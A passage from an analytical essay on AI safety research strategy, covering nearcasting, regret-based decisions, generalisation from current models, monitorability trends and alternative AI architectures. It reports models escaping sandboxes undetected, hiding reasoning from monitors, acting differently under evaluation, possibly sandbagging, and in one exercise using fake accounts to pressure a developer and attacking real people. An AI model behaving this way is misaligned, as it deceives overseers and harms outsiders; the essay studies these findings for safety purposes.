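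Karnofsky himself pointed out that the set-up implies an extraordinarily fast transition, since it puts powerful AI a year away in a world that still looks much as it does today. He expected a faster transition than most people did, but not that fast. He kept the set-up because a few momentous decisions are easier to think about than a long series of small ones, such as whether to release a slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous system for the twentieth time in a year. The simplification could distort the advice, though, because a plan for one big decision doesn't cover what a company that releases systems continually can learn from each one, or the commercial pressure it has to resist each time.

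One reader complained that the name "nearcasting" felt "pretty fake". Nowcasting has earned some trust in fields like weather and elections, where forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Nearcasting has no such record, so on this view its name gives it credibility it hasn't earned. The reader suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The complaint is fair as a criticism of the name. A nearcast is also conditional on powerful AI arriving in a world like today's, and if that never happens, nobody can check it.

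Calling Karnofsky's scenario an exercise in scenario planning would invite a different criticism. Scenario planners normally write three or four contrasting stories, and Lempert and colleagues compare a single scenario to a one-legged stool. Karnofsky planned to relax his assumptions afterwards, and his scenario's value as a guide to action depends a good deal on whether people do so.

### Giving an unlikely case the most weight

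In 2016, Christiano put rough numbers on the argument from urgency. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later. He reasoned that returns diminish: if AI arrives late, many other people will have worked on the problem by then, and an hour of work done today will have made little difference.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that powerful AI arrives soon and from known methods. Multiplying each case's probability by the value of an hour's work in it gives its weight in a decision about what to work on:

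soon, from known methods: 0.10 × 10 = 1.0

all other cases: 0.90 × 1 = 0.9

The early case gets slightly more than half of the total weight even though it has only a 10% chance of happening. Christiano gave the two figures separately, and his "more than 10%" was for prosaic AGI at any date, so combining them here is only an illustration. A researcher who accepts this calculation should plan mainly for the early case while still considering it unlikely.

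The result is sensitive to both the probability and the multiplier. If the early case has probability p, it dominates only when work in it is worth more than (1 − p)/p times as much as work in the other cases. At 10% the threshold is 9, so Christiano's guess of ten barely exceeds it. The threshold rises to 19 at 5% and 49 at 2%. If the probability is 10% but the true multiplier is three, the weights become 0.3 for the early case and 0.9 for the others, and the conclusion reverses. Christiano based the multiplier on what he called simple heuristics, which are weak support for a number that determines the conclusion.

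The multiplier also has to differ between kinds of work. A theory that needs fifteen years to mature would be worth nothing if powerful AI arrived in five. The calculation therefore favours work that could be ready early, which usually means work on systems that people already know how to build.

### Average results and worst regrets

All of this still relies on probabilities, and under deep uncertainty people may not have any they trust. The statistician L. J. Savage described a rule that doesn't need them. In each possible future, an option's regret is how far it falls short of the option that would have done best. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across those futures is smallest.

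The table applies this rule to invented payoffs for three ways to spend a research budget, with regrets in brackets.

| | Known methods suffice | Modified methods | New paradigm | Average at equal odds | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete work on known methods | 10 (0) | 6 (0) | 0 (4) | 5.3 | 4 |
| Abstract theory | 3 (7) | 3 (3) | 4 (0) | 3.3 | 7 |
| A split between them | 7 (3) | 5 (1) | 3 (1) | 5.0 | 3 |

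Concrete work has the highest average payoff if the three futures are equally likely. The split has the smallest worst regret. The payoffs assume that the first hours spent on any approach are the most productive, so the split does a little better than the midpoint of the other two rows. Without that assumption, the split's worst regret would be 3.5, which is still the smallest of the three.

The two rules conflict less than they seem to. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. If the first two futures are equally likely, whatever the chance of a new paradigm, concrete work has the best average as long as that chance is below 40%. Between 40% and 75% the split is best, and above 75% theory is best. People who can't agree on a figure might still agree on which range it falls in, which would be enough to make the decision.

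The regret rule has problems of its own, several of which Savage listed. Remote possibilities can have far too much influence on the result. Suppose we add a fourth future with a probability of one in a million, in which theory yields 20, the split 10 and concrete work nothing. The averages hardly change, but the worst regret of the split rises to 10 and that of concrete work to 20, so theory is now the choice under the rule. When a group uses the rule, a view has the same influence whether one person or everyone holds it, and members can manipulate the result by misreporting their opinions. For such reasons, Lempert and colleagues borrow the general idea of regret but don't apply Savage's rule mechanically.

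They also prefer strategies that change as information arrives. In their study of sustainable development, they rejected several strategies before finding one that did well across most futures. It set ten-year targets for environmental performance and adjusted policies every year to meet them, within limits on cost. A research field could similarly start with mostly concrete work and shift people towards other approaches if progress with known methods slowed. The table leaves out this option because it treats the budget as a single decision.

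It also assumes that no research does harm. In a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000*, Fred Iklé argued that Atoms for Peace helped nuclear weapons spread, although the United States had launched the programme in 1953 in response to concern about their spread. Kahn added that experts had predicted this and that the programme's supporters never checked. Another participant, Harold Orlans, doubted that any policy could have delayed the spread by more than a year or two. Safety research on known AI techniques might likewise make those techniques more useful and so hasten the danger. If concrete work had a payoff of −2 in the third future, its average would fall to 4.7, below that of the split.

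### How Google DeepMind words its assumption

Google DeepMind had to make this choice in its 2025 safety plan. Shah and colleagues base the plan on five assumptions, the first of which is that, for the foreseeable future, today's paradigm will remain "the dominant approach to increasing AI capability". Taken literally, this means only that no other approach will overtake current methods, which is a more cautious claim than that they will lead to AGI. However, the plan adds that the assumption would be false if progress slowed to a crawl before AI became capable of severe harm. It treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible but the date as highly uncertain.

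Some of the reasons Shah and colleagues give for the assumption are evidence about what will happen. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and a detailed study of power supply, chips, data and processing delays found that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. Other reasons are practical, such as needing some model to plan from, and don't affect whether the assumption is true. Shah and colleagues mostly keep the two kinds separate. They also acknowledge weak points, for example that the rising cost of computing power could push investors towards cheaper alternatives.

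The assumption shapes the details of the plan. Shah and colleagues want safeguards that are ready at any time, so they accept imperfect methods instead of more general theoretical guarantees that might come too late. Because they expect future systems to keep learning from feedback, they need a way to judge whether an action is good even when the system is more capable than its human judges. A large part of the plan therefore concerns "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people evaluate AI systems, for instance by pointing out flaws in each other's answers.

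They leave some dangers for later, including systems that edit their own weights and the novel risks of superintelligence. Waiting depends on another of the five assumptions, that capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that holds, researchers should see the postponed dangers coming. Progress could still be fast in calendar time if AI accelerates research, and the warning might then be short.

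In the table's terms, the plan splits effort but leans heavily towards concrete work. Shah and colleagues call this focus appropriate for a leading developer's main safety effort and recommend longer-term bets alongside it. The restriction to leading developers matters because a university or charity, unlike a developer, does not have to protect systems it is building and can concentrate on futures that developers neglect.

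Google DeepMind also influences whether its assumption that current methods will remain dominant comes true, because investing in those methods makes their dominance more likely. Iklé's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy was a chairman of the Federal Reserve whose prediction that the market will fall makes it fall. The company's influence makes the assumption safer as a forecast, but the company can't treat the assumption entirely as a fact about the outside world, because it could choose to invest in something else.

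### Looking where the light is good

Critics of work on existing techniques suspect that researchers choose it because it is convenient, like the drunk man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a street lamp, where the light is better, rather than where he dropped them. Language models are available, easy to experiment on, and yield publishable results, whether or not powerful AI will resemble them.

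The man in the joke knows that his keys are elsewhere. If he didn't, starting under the lamp could be sensible. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the keys are under the lamp, where an hour's search would find them 90% of the time, and a 70% chance that they are in the dark, where an hour's search would find them 10% of the time. His chance of finding them in the first hour is then 27% under the lamp and 7% in the dark. But if he searches under the lamp and fails, the chance that the keys are there drops to about 4%. A second hour there would succeed less than 4% of the time, compared with almost 10% in the dark, so he should move.

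Researchers can stay with a subject too long, and this is harder for them to notice. The man learns a lot from an hour of failed searching, but a safety researcher rarely gets such a clear sign that she is studying the wrong subject. She can go on learning true and interesting things about language models for years even if powerful AI turns out to be something else.

Each researcher may have good reasons to choose known techniques, but if all of them do, the field ends up with the first row of the table and gets nothing in the third future. Research effort also has diminishing returns, so the thousandth person to study language models probably adds less than the tenth person to study a neglected alternative. Individual incentives don't correct the problem. Shah and colleagues observe that the success of current methods has produced a large workforce whose skills fit those methods, and safety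 researchers acquire their skills and jobs in much the same way.

If a hundred researchers all begin with language models and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had started from different assumptions. They may also stop considering other possibilities. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission behind *Toward the Year 2000*, warned that "a preoccupation with only one picture may foreclose alternative paths" that society might prefer. People who plan only for the AI systems that companies are now building may never ask whether companies should build a safer kind. The two researchers who worked through Karnofsky's scenario had a similar worry, and predicted that readers would take such stories too seriously.

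Kahn's group's partial remedy was to treat the baseline as one projection among several. Kahn and Martel presented theirs as the first of ten, and Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* advises planners not to limit themselves to the most plausible or conventional situations. Lempert and colleagues went further. After finding a strategy that seemed robust, they asked a group of advisers to invent surprises that would break with current trends, then tested the strategy against them. Safety researchers could do the same with a plan like Google DeepMind's by specifying a few ways AI might change and checking which safeguards would still work. This would take few people away from concrete work. But the test would be only as good as the surprises they thought of, and people who have spent years on language models may find it hard to imagine anything very different.

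## Whether findings from today's systems hold for more capable ones

Developers might keep using today's AI techniques for ten years and still end up with systems that behave very differently from today's, because those systems are more capable. Findings about current AI could then be misleading, and plans based on them could fail. Parents can similarly learn little about how honest their son will be at thirty from his inability to tell a convincing lie as a toddler. Systems built on different principles raise further problems.

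### Abilities that appear with scale

In a series of essays in 2022, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that extending current trends is an unreliable way to predict future AI, because systems develop emergent capabilities, abilities that nobody designed in, as developers scale them up. Yet he also argued that well-chosen findings about current systems often stay true after such abilities appear.

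His standard example of an emergent capability is few-shot learning, in which a large enough language model can pick up a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no further training. Someone who had studied only smaller models would have concluded that each new task needs its own training run.

Adversarial examples, by contrast, persisted through that change. These are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a neural network gets them wrong. Researchers discovered them in 2013, a year after the start of modern deep learning. Pre-training and few-shot learning arrived later, but as far as Steinhardt knew in 2022, every neural network was still vulnerable to them. Training on such inputs, which works only partly, was also still the main remedy for all networks.

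The closest equivalent in a chatbot is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to break its safety rules. According to the UK government's summary of the first trends report from its AI Security Institute (AISI), every system the institute tested was still open to some form of bypass. But the time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works in general, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Steinhardt's finding was therefore useful for predicting that the weakness would persist, but not how hard it would be to exploit.

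His example of data efficiency is more surprising. From about 2016, researchers found that a pre-trained network needed fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more pre-training data reduced the number further. If that trend continues far enough, a handful of examples will do, which is few-shot learning. One finding about small systems thus pointed towards the very ability that upset other expectations. (Steinhardt drew the connection afterwards, which is a good deal easier than drawing it in 2016.)

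He also predicted how networks would behave in situations their training did not cover. On a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 10 (exactly what the developers intended), he put them at about 8, provided that the training data was reasonably varied and the network was already accurate on it. A network trained on American photographs might misread a French street sign, but probably by ignoring the text or mistaking the sign for a similar American one. He expected this to hold for more powerful networks too.

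Steinhardt thought this mattered for alignment. Like Cotra's Alex, a system that people reward for answers they approve of might learn to fool them instead of doing what they want. If these were two of a million equally natural ways to interpret the training, researchers would need about 20 yes-or-no facts to pick out the intended one, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. With only eight natural interpretations, they would need three. Steinhardt believed the number of natural interpretations was small. However, researchers can't get these facts by scoring answers, because the honest system and the deceptive one give the same answers wherever people can check. He hoped to get them from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, using better tools than existed in 2022.

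### The phage group

Machine learning was too young to offer many tests of whether findings generalise, so Steinhardt looked for more in biology. The phage group, whose researchers helped found molecular biology, studied viruses that infect bacteria (bacteriophages) because these were the simplest system available. Some biologists doubted that anything so simple could teach them much about complex organisms.

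The choice led the group to discoveries that included restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences and became the foundation of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod later studied the bacterium *E. coli* and worked out how networks of genes are regulated. Humans have about 30 trillion cells rather than one, and their gene regulation differs somewhat from a bacterium's, but most of the essential findings also held for humans.

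One objection is that all living things share a common ancestry and neural networks do not. Steinhardt had some sympathy for this, but replied that the phage group's bet had not looked obvious at the time, and that findings generalise because of some mechanism that people often recognise only in hindsight. This reply helps his case less than it might seem to, because if researchers recognise the mechanism only afterwards, they can't use it to decide beforehand which findings to trust.

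One reader raised a harder objection. The phage group already knew a great deal about the organisms it ultimately wanted to explain. In this reader's view, AI researchers lack that knowledge. They are like aliens with a completely different biology who study *E. coli* to learn about Earth's "general intelligences", which they have never met. The aliens might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two and navigate mainly by sensing chemicals.

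The objection is right about the final step to powerful AI, but AI researchers, unlike the aliens, can check intermediate steps. They can test what they believed about one generation of models against the next, and there have been several generations since 2022.

Steinhardt didn't want anyone to rely on current systems alone. He gave rough weights to the proxies that people use for future AI: 4 for current machine learning, 3 for complex systems in general and 2 for thought experiments, such as reasoning about an ideal optimiser. Evolution got 0.5, the economy 0.4 and humans 0.3, and three others got 0.2 or less. He gave single examples low weights because he preferred broad classes of evidence. Current machine learning has the largest weight, but it makes up only about 37% of the total of 10.7.

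Steinhardt thought it equally defensible to swap the weights for current machine learning and thought experiments, but indefensible to give either one five times the weight of the other, as he believed many people did without saying so. Another reader doubted that such weights mean much without a specific question, since future AI will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt himself had said that the right weights depend on the question, so his numbers are best read as a warning against relying on a single proxy.

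### Ruthenis's argument from general intelligence

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment, argued in 2023 for a position that those weights rule out. He held that the only relevant data about dangerous AI comes from humans, the proxy to which Steinhardt gave 0.3, and that current AI provides almost none. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI worth fearing is a system that can model the world, plan in secret towards its own goals and outwit people who resist.
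2. The only known systems that can do this are humans and some groups of humans.
3. Language models can't do it. The evidence that they are safe is largely evidence that no such plotting goes on inside them.
4. Nobody has shown that scaling up current training would produce a system that can.
5. The limits that make language models safe also stop them from transforming science, and AI companies are working to remove those limits.

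He concluded that studying language models may not reveal much about how to align a general intelligence, just as studying a gorilla's brain won't help anyone win an argument with a human about moral philosophy.

The fifth premise worried him most. He described a researcher who correctly establishes that current systems are safe and then stops thinking about safety. Later, the researcher finds a small change that removes some limit on what the systems can do, along with one of the properties the safety result depended on. Nobody notices, because everyone still thinks of the new system as a language model with a minor improvement.

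One can accept much of Ruthenis's argument without accepting its conclusion. A later review stated the strongest part more carefully, saying that theories that predict catastrophe from very capable AI also predict that weaker systems will behave about as well as they do. Suppose an optimistic theory gave a 95% chance that the chatbots of 2023 would behave acceptably, and a pessimistic theory gave 90%. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely should, after seeing the chatbots behave acceptably, raise their confidence in the optimistic one only from 50% to about 51%. The chatbots' good behaviour is then almost no evidence for optimism, as Ruthenis claimed, but other observations could still be informative if the two theories disagree about them.

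### Greenblatt's replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, made two objections. One was that AI doesn't have to be smarter than humans to transform the world. Systems with human-level ability that were aligned, cheap and 100 times as fast as humans could do more alignment research in a year than everyone had done so far. Evidence about systems of roughly human ability would be very useful, even if it did not apply to more capable ones.

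Greenblatt's other objection was that language model agents could plausibly replace human researchers while being unable to do any serious planning within a forward pass, which is one run of the network and produces one word fragment. The agents would then have to plan in writing, where people could read it, and most stories about hidden scheming would not apply. He put the chance of this at about 15%.

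Greenblatt also thought the claim that there is nearly no data was overstated. He agreed that well-behaved chatbots are weak evidence about more powerful systems. But he expected researchers to learn a good deal by experimenting on current models, for example by training one to have a dangerous trait and then studying it.

Ruthenis conceded that his title, which claimed there was nearly no data, might not have been the most accurate, and that he might have been too keen on a provocative headline. He still mostly stood by it. His core point was that we have little evidence that a general intelligence will share the limits of current models. He granted that current training gives some information about how rewards and optimisation shape a system. This is a substantial concession, because how developers train today's AI is the part that Cotra borrowed for her model of Alex.

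Another critic pointed out that language models could have turned out much worse. People mostly have to offer an animal something it already wants to get it to do anything, and models as useful as today's might have needed the same management. Ruthenis answered with a story about a tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a nearby industrial civilisation. The puppy grows up loyal, but the tribe learns nothing from this about whether the civilisation plans to destroy the tribe. The comparison seems unfair to language models because the puppy has no influence on the civilisation's plans, whereas AI companies train each generation of models in much the same way as the last and use current models to help build the next.

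### What later systems have done

Several of Ruthenis's claims about language models have not held up. He expected them to make no important scientific discoveries, but models have since proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. (He also doubted that they would invent whole new fields, which is harder to judge.) He pointed to the repeated failures of AutoGPT, a 2023 program in which a language model prompted itself to work through long tasks, and guessed that developers would need a better design before such agents could do much. But METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code (METR, 2026). Current agents can complete some of these tasks that would take humans weeks.

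Ruthenis also considered language models basically safe at any size, apart from misuse. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Ruthenis used "unsafe" to mean world-ending, and this incident was far from that. But it did involve planning and deceiving people, abilities he thought language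 models lacked.

In Ruthenis's defence, he said that language models would stay safe as long as developers kept the training setup of 2023, and developers have since added large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If that addition made the difference, his fifth premise looks right, because a modest change made systems that people still call language models both more capable and more dangerous. However, reinforcement learning was already a standard part of training in 2023, so researchers could collect data relevant to later systems by studying how it shaped the language models of the time.

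Greenblatt's 15% scenario has also become less likely. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The earlier models that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes at most. Solving mathematics problems is different from plotting, but a model that can do this much reasoning unseen has less need to plan in writing.

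### Measurements across generations

The mathematics test is part of a larger study of monitorability, which is how easily other systems can catch an AI agent misbehaving. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, used a literature review and interviews with 25 experts to assess how this oversight was likely to change. They expected the conditions it depends on to deteriorate unless somebody intervened. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in the models it tested before release.

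In one experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model from a developer that AISI did not name scored 32%.

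The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

Researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to do it consistently over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the result applies to models explicitly told to do this, and that AISI gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

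Anthropic also measures whether its models treat a situation as a test, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the figures for four recent models. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs of test awareness inside the network are connected to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

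| Property | Earlier models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics solved without written working, in student time | At most about 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Undetected escapes from the weakest sandbox, among attempts carried out | Under 15% | 45% (Mythos 5.2), 32% (unnamed model) |
| Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice | 32% (Opus 5) | 43% (Mythos 5.2) |
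| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | Minutes | Several hours |

Earlier models indicated the direction of change fairly well but its size poorly. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, as expected in the May report, but "some faster than we anticipated". The mathematics result is the clearest case. No earlier model in the series had passed six minutes, so nothing in those results suggested that the next would reach 40 minutes.

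These comparisons don't show whether findings from a small model hold for a large one built in the same way. Successive models differ in training as well as size, and companies disclose little about either. To isolate the effect of scale, a researcher would have to train models of several sizes with the same method and measure the same property in each. That is practical for small models but very expensive for frontier models, where the answer matters most.

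### When the system notices the test

Every measurement of this kind depends on a system behaving the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. This was true of the rats in the aflatoxin experiments, because a rat's liver processes poison the same way whether or not anyone is running an experiment. An AI system that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and more capable systems are generally better at recognising tests. So the proxy can become less reliable as it becomes more like the target system, which makes the extrapolator's circle harder to escape.

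A little algebra illustrates the problem. Let a be the share of test cases in which the system suspects a test. Then:

measured misbehaviour = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it classifies as real use and 0.5% of those it classifies as tests. If it identifies 30% of tests as tests, researchers will measure a misbehavior rate of about 7%. If its successor has the same two rates but identifies 95% of tests, they will measure about 1%. The successor will look seven times safer, although it will still misbehave 10% of the time in real use.

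In one test described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. This is compatible with Anthropic's 43%, because AISI counted cases in which the model considered the possibility, whereas Anthropic counted those in which awareness appeared to affect what the model did.

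The algebra also requires the two rates of misbehaviour, which are much harder to find. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test but offers little or no estimate of how much that awareness changes its behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could try to estimate this by running each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. But if a model suspects a test in 96% of cases, they will have few cases for comparison in which it doesn't.

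Both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations' dispute over the July incident is about whether the newer models behaved better because training had improved or because they noticed that someone was evaluating them. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but it might not if the models were responding to the evaluation.

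Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July exercise in simulation to find out why the model had attacked outsiders. They found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. This conclusion was wrong in the original incident, where the people were real.

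Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. This is a reason not to dismiss such behaviour as play-acting by a model that thinks nothing is at stake. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model has written that it believes the situation is simulated.

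Bad behaviour in a test is therefore more informative than good behaviour, at least for a model that usually suspects it is being tested. Steinhardt agreed in 2022 that measurements would be useless in the extreme case of an AI much smarter than humans that deliberately disguised its own workings, and thought researchers should aim never to train such a system. To avoid training one, they would have to recognise the danger while their measurements still work, and recent models have already made the tests harder to interpret.

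### A verdict that depends on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models it covers. It lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that awareness of testing might be more common than Anthropic believes. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's previous risk report rated it very low.

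In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess agreed with Anthropic's view that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

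The reason for a low estimate determines how long the estimate stays valid. As a rough model, multiply three chances together:

risk = (system tries to cause a catastrophe) × (it is able to) × (safeguards fail)

Suppose that system A has a 10% chance of trying, a 1% chance of being able to succeed and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The risk is 0.05%. System B is far more capable but better aligned, with a 0.2% chance of trying and a 50% chance of each of the other two, so its risk is also 0.05%. If developers improve both systems until they are certainly able to succeed, and the other numbers stay the same, the risk from B doubles to 0.1%, while the risk from A rises a hundredfold to 5%.

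On the reviewers' account, the models of July 2026 were more like A. Their verdict may be perfectly correct for those models, but it can't be passed on to a successor whose main difference is that it can do more. (The example is generous to A, since a more capable system would probably also be better at defeating safeguards.)

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible, and called for deeper work on evaluation awareness. The argument from limited capabilities held each time, but METR had to make it again for each new set of models, with a smaller margin.

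It also requires knowing what a model can't do, which is becoming harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't find a limit without more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the model's mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions, and partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic. A model that recognised a test of its abilities could also underperform on purpose, which is why Anthropic has to argue separately in its report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.

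In November METR reviewed another part of the August report, on the risk from AI that automates AI research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, the limits that the October verdict relied on were already starting to disappear in the models it covered.

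## What happens to the model if a new kind of AI arrives

The systems in these comparisons differed in ability, but all were language models. Powerful AI could instead come from a different learning algorithm, in which case researchers who had studied only language models would have studied the wrong kind of system. How much that would matter depends on when the new algorithm arrived, how fast it improved, and how much of what they had learned still applied to it.

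### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, who was sceptical earlier about how much learning algorithms have improved, works mainly on the safety of "brain-like AGI", meaning AI built on the same principles as the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, by which he means able to work things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He doesn't argue for this belief, but he does argue that there is a far better algorithm that nobody has found yet.

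Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. There are dozens of contradictory theories of how it works. If any of them were complete, somebody could turn it into a program that reasons and runs companies. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. People invented farming, science and computers with that one design, which has barely changed since our ancestors lived on the African savannah.

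The cortex proves that some physical system can do these things, but not that language models can't do them another way, or that the brain's method would run efficiently on our chips. One commenter on the essay cites Beren Millidge, who knows both neuroscience and machine learning, for the view that AI researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. If Millidge is right, we may already have most of the algorithm that is supposed to be missing.

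Byrnes expects the new algorithm to need so little computing power that one consumer graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed. He puts the training cost at a thousandth of what developers were spending on language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish such a run in 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days, which is close to the couple of weeks Byrnes has in mind. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford this.

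Byrnes also expects the last stage of research to be short. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he thinks 0–30 person-years of work would take it to superintelligence, whereas the "AI 2027" scenario assumes millions of person-years for language models to make the same progress. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text, but it is then unclear how to take them far beyond what humans know. A system that has to work everything out for itself is useless for a long time, but if it can reach human level without copying people, Byrnes sees little to stop it from going further. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

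On this account, the new AI would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, and possibly within a single training run. It might not reach the market before then. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that this was "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

He also estimates that more than 95% of his colleagues in AI safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He complains that many of them readily agree, when asked, that AI algorithms might change in important ways before then, but answer every other question about the future as if no such change will come.

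A real danger of reasoning from existing techniques is that the assumption starts as a condition ("if known methods are enough") but is easy to leave out when writing down the conclusions. Still, reasoning this way is not always a mistake, because nobody can experiment on an undiscovered algorithm. Byrnes is in the same position and has also chosen a proxy he can study, the brain.

### What Byrnes thought in 2026

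In early 2026 Byrnes discussed with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, how his views had held up. He no longer says that language models will "plateau", because a system can keep improving in some ways and never improve in others. Chess engines, for example, are still getting better at chess. He admitted that, if forced to guess in advance, he would probably have underestimated how much language models can now do.

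Byrnes still thinks language models lack open-ended learning. He doubts that millions of them, sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore but no new training data, would keep inventing new knowledge and building on it. Humans in a comparable position invented language, science and a global economy.

Byrnes's reason is that most of a language model's knowledge is in its weights, which stop changing after training. Anything it discovers later goes into its context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at one time. Byrnes allows that a model might come up with an important new mathematical concept, but he doesn't think it could absorb that concept, play with it for months and build a new field on top of it.

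Liron suggested a fix in which another program takes notes on the model's work and starts a new training run every few days. Byrnes replied that a new field has no human examples to imitate, so something else would have to decide which changes to keep. If the rule is to keep whatever gets results, he expects the system to become more ruthless the longer the training continues, and under any other rule he expects it to get worse. So he thinks even a successful fix would produce a system with a different character from today's models.

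He and Liron compared language models to aeroplanes and the next kind of AI to rockets. An expert in aeroplane design may be little help with a rocket, and a heat shield doesn't improve an aeroplane. Likewise, progress towards the new kind of AI wouldn't make language models any better, so it could go unnoticed.

### Why LeCun expects a different architecture

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also thinks language models are the wrong route. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build an alternative at his own company, AMI. He gives his reasons in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google.

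LeCun's first reason is that video is harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable anyway. Scientists deal with unpredictable detail by ignoring it. For example, they can use the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, to relate a gas's pressure to its temperature without tracking individual molecules. LeCun wants AI that finds useful simplifications like this itself.

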